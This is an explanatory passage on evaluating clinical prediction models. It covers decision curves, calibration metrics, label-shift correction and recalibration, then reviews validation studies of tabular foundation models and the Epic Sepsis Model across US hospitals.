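Because clinicians may disagree about the threshold, a decision curve plots net benefit across all reasonable ones. At each threshold, the model flags patients whose predicted risk is at least that high. The table shows points on such a curve for the model in the running example at a 1% event rate, assuming bell-shaped scores and correct predicted risks. Net benefit is per 10,000 admissions.

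| Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Net benefit of the model | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 1,428 | 71 | 0 |
| 2% | 77 | 810 | 60 | −102 |
| 5% | 61 | 326 | 44 | −421 |
| 10% | 47 | 141 | 32 | −1,000 |
| 20% | 33 | 50 | 20 | −2,375 |

The model now flags fewer patients as the threshold rises, so it beats both alternatives at every threshold in the table, including 10%, where the original 1,070 alerts did more harm than good.

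At 5%, it has a net benefit of 44, compared with 28 for the original alerts. Under these assumptions, the cut-off that gives 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity corresponds to a true risk of only about 1.6%. A model that raised those alerts at a predicted risk of 5% would overestimate the risk at the cut-off about threefold. It would still have an AUROC of 0.93, but the hospital would lose more than a third of the possible net benefit because the predicted risks were too high.

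## Whether predicted risks stay correct

An alert threshold has its intended meaning only if the predicted risks are correct. In an external validation with two million patients, two British scores for the 10-year risk of cardiovascular disease had similar AUROCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, point out that QRISK2 was well calibrated but Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing by AUROC would therefore favour the score that selects almost twice as many of these men for treatment.

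### Intercept, slope and the integrated calibration index

Calibration-in-the-large is the agreement between the average predicted risk and the event rate. Its usual measure is the calibration intercept, which is ideally 0 and turns negative when resampling inflates the risks. With p for a patient's predicted risk and logit(p) for its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), researchers fit a single number, a, to the outcomes of the test patients:

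logit(actual risk) = a + logit(p)

A second fit adds the calibration slope, b:

logit(actual risk) = a₂ + b × logit(p)

The ideal calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. Overfitting usually has this effect. A slope above 1 means the predicted risks are too close to the average.

The table gives patients' actual risk at each of four predicted risks, for three miscalibrated models. The two models with a wrong slope happen to be correct at a predicted risk of 10%.

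| Predicted risk | Actual risk if the intercept is −1 | Actual risk if the slope is 0.5 | Actual risk if the slope is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 3.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 14% | 18% | 46% |
| 60% | 36% | 29% | 85% |

A calibration plot has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of patients with the outcome on the vertical axis, so a perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. With an intercept of −1, the curve lies below the diagonal throughout. With a slope of 0.5, the curve starts above the diagonal, crosses it at 10% and ends far below it. With a slope of 1.5, the curve starts below the diagonal and ends above it.

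AUROC cannot detect any of these errors, because actual risk rises with predicted risk in every column, so correcting the predictions would not change the patients' order. Flores and colleagues describe AUROC as measuring an ideally calibrated version of the model instead of the risks the model produces. Testing on a random split of one hospital's data also tends to miss a wrong intercept, because the average predicted risk matches the event rate in both parts of the data.

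A model that predicts the event rate for every patient is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) included this kind of constant prediction among the 21 methods it compared on TabArena's two-class tables, and it ranked first on one of the paper's calibration measures.

An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 can still hide errors, for example if the risks are too high in the middle of the range and too low at both ends. The integrated calibration index (ICI) captures these by averaging the vertical distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal:

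ICI = (1/N) × Σ |pᵢ − c(pᵢ)|

N is the number of patients, and c(p) is the value at predicted risk p of a smooth curve fitted to the outcomes. If a model overestimates risk by 10 percentage points for one patient in ten and predicts the correct risk for the rest, its ICI is 0.01.

The ICI is an average over patients, so errors in a range of predicted risk with few patients have little effect on it. *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2019) compared models that predicted death within 30 days for 6,932 people with a heart attack. Logistic regression had the lowest ICI (0.014), followed by boosted trees (0.021) and a random forest (0.027). But logistic regression also had the largest gap between predicted and observed risk at any point on the curve (0.238), and the random forest had the smallest (0.066).

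The curve is an estimate, so it needs enough patients to be reliable. Van Calster and colleagues mention a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it, which means 10,000 patients if 2% have the outcome. For small datasets, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope. They also reject the older Hosmer–Lemeshow test, as does *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, guidance published in the *BMJ*. The test sorts patients into arbitrary risk groups and gives a P value that does not indicate the size or direction of the error.

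### Correcting for a changed event rate

If only the event rate differs between two hospitals, the standard label-shift formula can correct the predicted risks. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive it from Bayes' rule. For a patient with features x at a hospital with event rate π, the odds of the outcome are:

p(y = 1 | x) / p(y = 0 | x) = [p(x | y = 1) / p(x | y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

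The first factor on the right is how much more common these features are among patients with the outcome than among those without it. If the features have the same distribution within each outcome class at both hospitals, this factor is the same too. Dividing the odds at the new hospital by the odds at the old one then leaves only the event rates:

new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

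If the event rate rises from 4.9% to 19%, the multiplier for the odds is (0.19 / 0.81) / (0.049 / 0.951), or about 4.55. A predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying these by 4.55 gives odds of 0.506, so the corrected risk is about 34%.

The assumption fails when the event rate differs because the patients differ. In the earlier lactate example, the hospital with sicker patients had an event rate of 27.5% instead of 10%, yet hospital A's predicted risks were correct there. The formula would multiply the odds by 3.4 and turn a correct predicted risk of 30% into 59%.

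Published validations show how well the formula would have worked in practice. The stroke and sepsis results below come from *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026). The prostate cancer and brain injury results come from *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017), and the coronary artery disease result comes from Van Calster and colleagues. The formula's shift is the logarithm of its multiplier, calculated here from the event rates. The required shift is the calibration intercept the researchers found.

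| Outcome | Event rate, old → new | Shift from the formula | Shift required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or dependency after a stroke | 80% → 55% | −1.19 | −1.1 to −1.5 |
| Death with sepsis | 4.9% → 19% | +1.52 | +1.2 to +1.5 |
| Slow-growing prostate cancer | 20% → 49% | +1.35 | +2.58 |
| Death after a brain injury | 24% → 34% | +0.49 | −0.01 |
| Coronary artery disease | 31% → 44% | +0.56 | −1.04 |

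The formula would have removed most of the error for stroke and sepsis, but only about half of it for prostate cancer. For brain injury, it would have added error to risks that were correct on average, because the predictors already accounted for the higher death rate. It would have performed worst on the coronary model, where the predicted risks were already too high and the formula would have raised them further because the disease was more common among the new patients.

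Saerens and colleagues also offer a method for when the new event rate is unknown. It starts from the old event rate, corrects every new patient's risk with the formula, takes the average corrected risk as its next estimate of the event rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. In a test on artificial data, a neural network was trained on data with a 50% event rate and applied to data with a 10% rate, which the method estimated as 14.7% on average. Correcting the risks with this estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% obtained with the true rate.

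The method relies on the same assumption as the formula, but its errors can be much larger. In the lactate example, 90% of patients at the hospital with sicker patients have a high lactate. At hospital A, only 60% of the patients who had the outcome had a high lactate, so under this assumption no event rate could produce 90%. The method's estimate of the event rate would keep rising towards 100%, although the true rate is 27.5%.

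### A test against known true risks

On real data, nobody knows a patient's true risk, only whether the outcome occurred. Ebrahim, a statistician at Alexandria University, avoided this problem by simulating patients with known risks. In October 2026, before the main run, Ebrahim registered a protocol that set how large a difference would count as better or worse.

The study compares three foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a penalised logistic regression that stays stable when events are few and whose average predicted risk matches the event rate in its development data. The 48 core scenarios combine event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients, and four kinds of relationship between eight predictors and the outcome. Ten more scenarios add difficulties such as irrelevant columns. Ebrahim drew at least 150 development samples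 per scenario for each foundation model.

TabPFN-3.5 had an ICI equivalent to that of penalised regression in 44 of the 48 core scenarios and better in four. Mitra-v2 was equivalent in 44, better in two and inconclusive in two. TabICLv2 was equivalent in 40, better in four and worse in four. "Equivalent" is a loose label, because even predictions equal to the true risks were rated equivalent to penalised regression, rather than better, in 12 scenarios.

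All of TabPFN-3.5's wins over the regression came at the smallest sample size and lowest event rate, where about six of 200 patients had the outcome. Its ICI was 0.005 to 0.008 lower there, a useful gain when the average risk is 0.03. The regression's predicted risks were far too extreme, with a median calibration slope of 0.53 in the simplest of these scenarios. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, the regression's median slopes were still 0.72 to 0.75, while TabPFN-3.5's predicted risks tended to be slightly too close to the average.

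Larger samples helped less than one might expect. Ebrahim counted a model as adequately calibrated if its intercept was within 0.1 of the ideal, its slope was between 0.9 and 1.1, and its average risk was within 1 percentage point of the truth (0.3 points at a 3% event rate). These are the shares of development samples that met this standard with 3,000 patients:

| Event rate | Penalised regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
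|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

Chance explains much of the poor result at 3%. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives an approximate standard error for a calibration intercept:

standard error = 1 / √[Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, the standard error of the intercept is at least 0.107 on the log-odds scale. Even if the intercept were the only thing left to estimate, its error would therefore exceed the ±0.1 limit in about a third of samples. Changing the algorithm would not fix this, because the sample contains only about 90 events.

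TabICLv2's much worse result has a different cause, its softmax temperature. The model divides its log-odds by this number, which its developers set to 0.9, and that moves every risk further from 50%. A risk of 3% becomes 2.1%. In the simulation with a 3% event rate and 3,000 patients, TabICLv2's average predicted risk was about 2.3%. When Ebrahim raised the temperature to 1.0, the share of adequately calibrated samples at a 10% event rate rose from 8–13% to 62–71%. Lowering TabPFN-3.5's temperature from 1.0 to 0.9 made its calibration worse. Dividing every patient's log-odds by the same number does not change their order, so it does not change AUROC. A leaderboard that scores two-class tables by AUROC, as TabArena does, therefore gives developers little reason to get this setting right.

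Ebrahim also tested whether the conclusions depended on the chosen scenarios, using 1,000 random designs with 150 to 4,000 patients, 4 to 30 predictors and event rates of 2% to 40%. A statistical model fitted to the results then predicted the results of the 48 core scenarios. The protocol required the predictions to agree with the core results in at least 40 scenarios, but they agreed in only 12 for TabPFN-3.5, 12 for TabICLv2 and 15 for Mitra-v2. The statistical model predicted a larger advantage for foundation models at 200 patients than the core scenarios showed, and small losses at 3,000 patients that they did not show.

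The protocol treats the random designs as the more general result, and they favour foundation models more than the paper's title suggests. Each foundation model had an ICI more than 0.01 lower than penalised regression's in 25% to 38% of designs, mostly small ones with many predictors, and none was worse by that much in any design. This is encouraging because hospital tables often have many columns and few events. But the percentages come from the same statistical model that failed to reproduce the core scenarios, and 30 predictors is far fewer than the hundreds in some intensive care tables.

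### Real patients with a different event rate

Ebrahim repeated the comparison on four clinical datasets and labels these results exploratory because the analysis departed from the protocol in several ways. Where the event rate did not shift, TabPFN-3.5's advantage in small samples mostly reappeared. For death within 14 days of a stroke, its ICI was 0.024 lower than that of penalised regression with 200 development patients, but the two models' ICIs were practically the same with 3,000.

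Every model's predicted risks had large errors when the event rate changed between development and testing. In the stroke data, Ebrahim developed models on British patients, 80% of whom died or were dependent after six months, and tested them on patients in other countries, where the rate was 55%. In the sepsis data, the development admissions did not meet the current definition of sepsis and had a death rate of 4.9%, while the test admissions met it and had a rate of 19%. A larger development sample did not help in either case, and TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 did slightly worse than penalised regression.

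The sepsis test is an extreme case because its only inputs were age, sex and the number of previous or current sepsis episodes. The models therefore had no information about organ failure, which the definition of sepsis requires. Laboratory results might have reflected some of the increase in risk, but a foundation model cannot predict from its context that deaths will be four times as common among the new patients.

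### Recalibration with local patients

Recalibration uses outcomes from local patients to adjust the predicted risks. There are three common methods:

- Intercept recalibration adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds, so that the average predicted risk equals the local event rate.
- Logistic recalibration, also known as Platt scaling, estimates both an intercept and a slope: logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(p).
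- Isotonic regression replaces the predicted risks with a staircase that follows the local outcomes as closely as possible without ever going down.

Intercept recalibration is safer than the event-rate formula and needs little more information, only the local event rate and local patients' predicted risks. At the hospital with sicker patients in the lactate example, the average predicted risk is already 27.5%, so the method would correctly change nothing. Where the outcome was simply rarer, it would give the same answer as the formula. It cannot fix a wrong slope, and logistic recalibration worked better in *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study of a model in use at a New York health system.

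Isotonic regression can correct a curve of any rising shape, but it also fits chance patterns. If none of the 40 local patients with the lowest scores had the outcome, it gives anyone with a score that low a risk of exactly 0%. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) notes that these zeros can make log loss infinite, which happens if even one patient with a predicted risk of zero has the outcome. In Ebrahim's simulations, isotonic regression gave the worst calibration with both 100 and 500 local patients.

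These are some of Ebrahim's results for logistic recalibration:

| Situation | Local patients | ICI before | ICI after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke, event rate 80% → 55% | 500 | 0.20–0.22 | 0.014–0.023 |
| Sepsis, event rate 4.9% → 19% | 500 | 0.12–0.14 | 0.025–0.033 |
| Simulation: penalised regression from 200 patients, event rate 3% | 500 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| Simulation: TabPFN-3.5 with 500 patients, event rate 10% | 100 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

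Recalibration removed most of the error where the event rate had changed, but it more than doubled the error in the last row, where the development and local patients came from the same population. At a 10% event rate, 100 local patients include only about ten events. By the formula above, the standard error of the new intercept is at least 0.33, so the predicted odds could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.4. That error is small compared with a shift of 1.5 on the log-odds scale, but large compared with the error of a model that was already nearly right.

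Recalibration worsened calibration even with 500 local patients when the model already had 3,000 development patients from the same population. It raised the ICI of TabPFN-3.5, Mitra-v2 and penalised regression by 0.004 to 0.011. The relative increase could be large, since TabPFN-3.5 had an ICI of only about 0.007 at a 10% event rate before recalibration.

Studies on generic tables, where training and test rows come from the same source, support the same conclusion. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that Platt scaling improved log loss in only 49.8% of cases. Strong models such as CatBoost and TabICL usually did better without recalibration, although this may be partly because fitting the correction meant holding back training rows. Beta calibration, which fits a more flexible smooth curve, improved log loss in 67.1% of cases. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) also found that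 smooth corrections outperformed those that sort predictions into bins, based on nearly 2,000 experiments with tables and images.

A team can use a series of statistical tests to choose how much of a model to change. Vergouwe and colleagues first test whether refitting all the model's coefficients to local patients is clearly better than leaving the model alone. If it is, they compare the refit with intercept recalibration and then with logistic recalibration, stopping at the simplest method that the refit does not clearly beat. For the prostate cancer model, this procedure led to a new intercept. Refitting all seven coefficients to the 278 local men would have produced risks that were too extreme, with an expected slope of 0.86 in new patients. Using only the first 100 men would have lowered the expected slope to 0.76.

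Passing a test after recalibration is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated. Ebrahim tried a rule that recalibrates a model if one test detects miscalibration and then applies a second test. Only about half of the recalibrated models that passed the second test were adequately calibrated. Recalibration also cannot distinguish between patients with the same predicted risk. For example, a model that overlooks an interaction might predict a 20% risk for two groups whose true risks are 10% and 30%. That prediction can be correct on average but wrong for both groups.

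Small hospitals may not have enough patients for recalibration. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* (Brown, Malin and Davis, 2026) examines a readmission score used at an academic hospital in Tennessee and two satellite hospitals in mostly rural areas. It calculates how many patients each hospital would need under published guidelines.

| Hospital | Patients required | Patients available |
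|---|---|---|
| Academic | 14,224 | 42,303 |
| First satellite | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second satellite | 15,299 | 905 |

These requirements are about 30 times the 500 patients in Ebrahim's tests, but they are meant to give precise estimates, and 500 patients can be enough to reduce a large error. The satellites' results are consistent with this. Recalibrating on the available local patients brought their average calibration closer to the ideal than the academic hospital's correction did, but the results varied more.

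Pooling patients from all three hospitals did not solve the problem, because the academic hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them and the pooled correction was almost the same as the one from that hospital alone. Randomly repeating local patients until their number met the guidelines appeared to help at the first satellite hospital but not the second. Repetition adds no new outcomes, so any gain is hard to explain and may be due to chance.

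## The Epic Sepsis Model across US hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model comes with the health record software that Epic Systems supplies to more than half of US hospitals and health systems. It is an unusually well-documented example of the gap between the performance a developer reports and the performance in individual hospitals, and several of the problems described so far contributed to that gap. The model was not selected using a generic benchmark, so its results cannot show whether leaderboards are a good way to choose an algorithm.

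Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model, a penalised logistic regression, in 2018, and version 2, which uses gradient-boosted trees, in 2022. Both score each patient from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and trigger an alert when the score is high enough. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 and more than 100 organisations still used version 1, according to Epic figures cited in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

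### Version 1 and what it learned to predict

Epic built version 1 with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, researchers in Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 on close to 40,000 hospitalisations at their own institution, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis during the rest of their stay. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, and that Epic disputed the study.

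Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the labels for the discrepancy. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign in different ways. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise and when. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not accuse the company of a faulty analysis.

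Version 1 had looked better in an earlier test that used billing codes as labels. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had an Epic employee among its authors, covered 8,206 hospitalisations at five Colorado hospitals. The AUROC was 0.73. The positive predictive value was 44%, but 18% of the hospitalisations had a sepsis code, and at an event rate of 5% the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a positive predictive value of about 16%. Patients also reached the alert threshold late, a median of seven hours after staff had taken the first blood sample for lactate, a test that often indicates a suspicion of sepsis.

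In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this timing using data from 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score up to each of three points in the stay.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
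| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or lactate | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. The model's inputs also included antibiotics, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. Unlike the diagnosis codes in which Ramadan and colleagues found a leak, the antibiotic order is already in the record when the model makes its prediction. But a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics learns little from an alert that comes afterwards.

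Reliance on such orders probably explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Predicting sepsis earlier, from less data, is harder for any model.

Version 1's performance also varied between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) summarises a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals, which found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple health conditions were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 encounters in Houston. Of the encounters with an alert, 31.4% involved sepsis at some point, but only 7.6%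 involved sepsis within six hours after the alert. The median warning time was zero minutes.

### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four health systems. Each system had tuned the model on its own past patients before deploying it. The researchers defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected infection, indicated by a body fluid culture and antibiotics, together with worsening organ function. For each system, they found the score threshold that would flag 60% of the patients with sepsis before they met the criteria.

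| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but Oregon had the highest positive predictive value because sepsis was more than three times as common there. At these thresholds, an alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 15 at MetroHealth (0.60 / 0.04) and by only 5 in Oregon (0.60 / 0.12). If the two had swapped sepsis rates, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct, compared with about 8% of Oregon's.

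The thresholds are a more practical problem because local tuning did not put the scores on a common scale. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not in any of the other three systems. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold of 37 could miss far more patients than it expected, and one that copied Michigan's threshold of 14 could get far more false alerts.

Wong and colleagues suggest that patient mix explains much of the variation in AUROC. At Emory and MetroHealth, 60% to 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% to 44% in Michigan and Oregon, where the data came only from large referral hospitals. Sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict, partly because the other patients on the ward are also very ill. This explanation fits the results for version 1 at nine hospitals and the earlier lactate example with sicker patients.

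The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some of the earliest cases. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity to about 42%.

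### One score per patient or every score

A model that produces a score every 15 minutes may score a patient hundreds of times. A patient-level evaluation summarizes each patient's scores as one number, usually the highest score, and tests whether patients with sepsis have higher numbers than the rest. A prediction-level evaluation takes each score separately and tests whether sepsis followed it within a fixed period, called the horizon.

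The two invented patients below show the difference. The alert threshold is 25 and the horizon is eight hours.

| Hours after arrival | Patient A (sepsis at hour 30) | Patient B (no sepsis) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 31 |
| 20 | 15 | 28 |
| 28 | 33 | 8 |

Suppose a patient-level evaluation uses patient A's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, 33, and patient B's highest score from the whole stay, 31. Patient A ranks higher, so the AUROC is 1. One of the two flagged patients has sepsis, so the positive predictive value is 50%. At the prediction level, only A's last score came within eight hours before sepsis. It is higher than six of the other seven scores, so the AUROC is 0.86. Only one of the four scores that reached the threshold was correct, so the positive predictive value is 25%.

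*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, at three Boston-area hospitals. The hospitals ran version 2 with its scores hidden from staff and had not tuned it to their patients.

| Method | AUROC | Positive predictive value | False alerts per true alert |
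|---|---|---|---|
| Patient level | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Prediction level | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the patient-level method is biased in the model's favour because it uses the outcome to decide which scores count. The evaluation leaves out Patient A's false alert at hour 2 because the researchers know that sepsis began at hour 30, which a nurse seeing the alert would not have known.

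Differences in length of stay can also inflate the result. Suppose the scores are independent random numbers unrelated to sepsis. If one patient has m scores and another has n, the chance that the first has the higher maximum is m / (m + n). A patient with sepsis can have 32 scores in an eight-hour window, whereas the median patient without sepsis in this study stayed 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores. A model producing such scores would rank the patient with sepsis higher in 32/51, or 63%, of such pairs.

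The real effect must be smaller, because successive scores for one patient are similar and many patients developed sepsis within their first eight hours in hospital. The effect can also lower a model's AUROC. In the Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, but patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had many more chances of a high score. This may be why version 1 had an AUROC below 0.5 before treatment orders. The AUROC of 0.87 for whole stays is probably biased upward, because patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 268 hours.

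### What the prediction-level method leaves open

The prediction-level result depends on the horizon. Wong and colleagues evaluated the same scores at three horizons, keeping each health system's threshold fixed. The ranges cover the four systems.

| Horizon | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Flagged scores per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.75–0.86 | 2–4% | 24–69 |
| 12 hours | 0.75–0.85 | 3–5% | 21–35 |
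| Rest of the stay | 0.72–0.83 | 13–26% | 4–8 |

Whether the model produces four false alerts or 60 for each true one depends partly on the horizon, which is how early a warning can come and still count as correct. A high score five hours before sepsis is a false alert under a four-hour horizon, even though it might have been the most useful warning. Under the longest horizon, a high score a week before sepsis counts as correct, even if something else caused it. Clinicians need to choose the horizon based on what they would do after an alert.

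The AUROC of 0.62 from Tuttle and colleagues is also much lower than these results, and the lack of tuning is only one possible reason. They took the highest score from the previous two hours, calculated an AUROC for each hour of the stay, and averaged these hourly values, weighted by the number of patients still in hospital. This compares patients only with others at the same stage of their stay. Sepsis and high scores were both most common soon after arrival, so pooling all hours would give the model credit for that pattern. The average also includes later hours with very few events, because 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. The 0.62 is a better guide to how well the model picks out patients at a given hour than to its performance over a whole stay.

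Neither method measures how many patients staff would treat sooner. A prediction-level evaluation counts ten high scores in a row for one patient as ten alerts, but a nurse who examined the patient after the first might dismiss the other nine in a few seconds.

### Muting repeated alerts

After a patient's first alert, hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that early false alerts are common in patients who later develop sepsis, and that these mute later alerts closer to onset. In the invented example, patient A's alert at hour 2 would mute the model until hour 10. If sepsis had begun at hour 11 instead of hour 30, a second alert could have come at most an hour before onset.

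This does not prove that muting causes staff to miss patients, because the evaluation may treat a muted score as no alert. A correct alert seven hours before sepsis would then be followed by several hours of apparent misses, even though staff had already been warned. A fairer test would count how many patients with sepsis had at least one alert early enough to act on, and how many alerts staff received in total.

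Wong and colleagues also simulated muting alerts for eight hours. This greatly reduced the number of alerts at all four health systems, but the share of correct alerts remained low. Muting does not improve the model's ability to identify which patients have sepsis.

### The same scores under three definitions of sepsis

Measured performance also depends on how the outcome is defined, even when the model and patients stay the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham's nine Boston-area hospitals. They had trained it locally on about 250,000 earlier encounters, using the Sepsis-3 definition.

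They then evaluated the scores under Sepsis-3 and two other definitions. SEP-1, the basis for hospital quality reporting in the US, requires signs of widespread inflammation and organ dysfunction. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance, requires sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC | AUPRC |
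|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 0.11 |

The 0.09 AUROC gap between the SEP-1 and Adult Sepsis Event definitions is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. If two hospitals used different definitions, the one with the higher AUROC might not have the better model.

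Dutta and colleagues describe performance as highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of AUPRC but not of AUROC. Sepsis was more common under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1, which could explain much of its higher AUPRC. The Adult Sepsis Event was also more common than sepsis under SEP-1, so its event rate cannot explain its low AUPRC. Timing is a more likely cause, because half of the Adult Sepsis Events began within 1.7 hours of arrival, when the model had few test results. SEP-1 dates the onset later and defines it partly by abnormal vital signs and laboratory results, which are also among the model's inputs.

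The choice of patients affected the AUROC even more than the definition of sepsis did. About 68% of the encounters were emergency visits after which the patient went home, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% had sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 across all encounters. The overall figure includes many easy comparisons between very ill patients and people with minor problems. A hospital that wants alerts mainly for admitted patients can expect an AUROC closer to 0.75.

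A score of 60 also does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues divided the scores by 100 and treated them as risks, the average calibration error under the Sepsis-3 definition was 0.05, larger than the event rate of 0.029. A threshold of 9 gave the best balance of sensitivity and specificity. With it, the model flagged 21% of encounters and found 82% of the sepsis cases, but only 11% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Even at very high thresholds, the positive predictive value never exceeded 50%.

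### Evidence in favour of version 2

Version 2 performed better than version 1 at all four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. At 60% sensitivity, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, against 7% to 14%. Its AUROCs were also close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported from three sites, so the large gap between Epic's figures and the AUROC that researchers measured for version 1 in Michigan has not reappeared.

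Version 2 also seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect. When Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning before those orders ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. At Mass General Brigham, excluding scores after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics did not lower the AUROC under Sepsis-3. Excluding scores after the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, although Dutta and colleagues conclude that there was no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same test, which suggests that the remaining patients had a higher sepsis rate, so timing alone may not explain the drop in AUROC.

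One weakness of the four-system comparison is that staff saw alerts from version 2 but not from version 1. An alert could have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, making the alert more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, which makes a large effect less likely. The silent run at Mass General Brigham did not have this problem, and its AUROC of 0.89 is within the range for the four systems.

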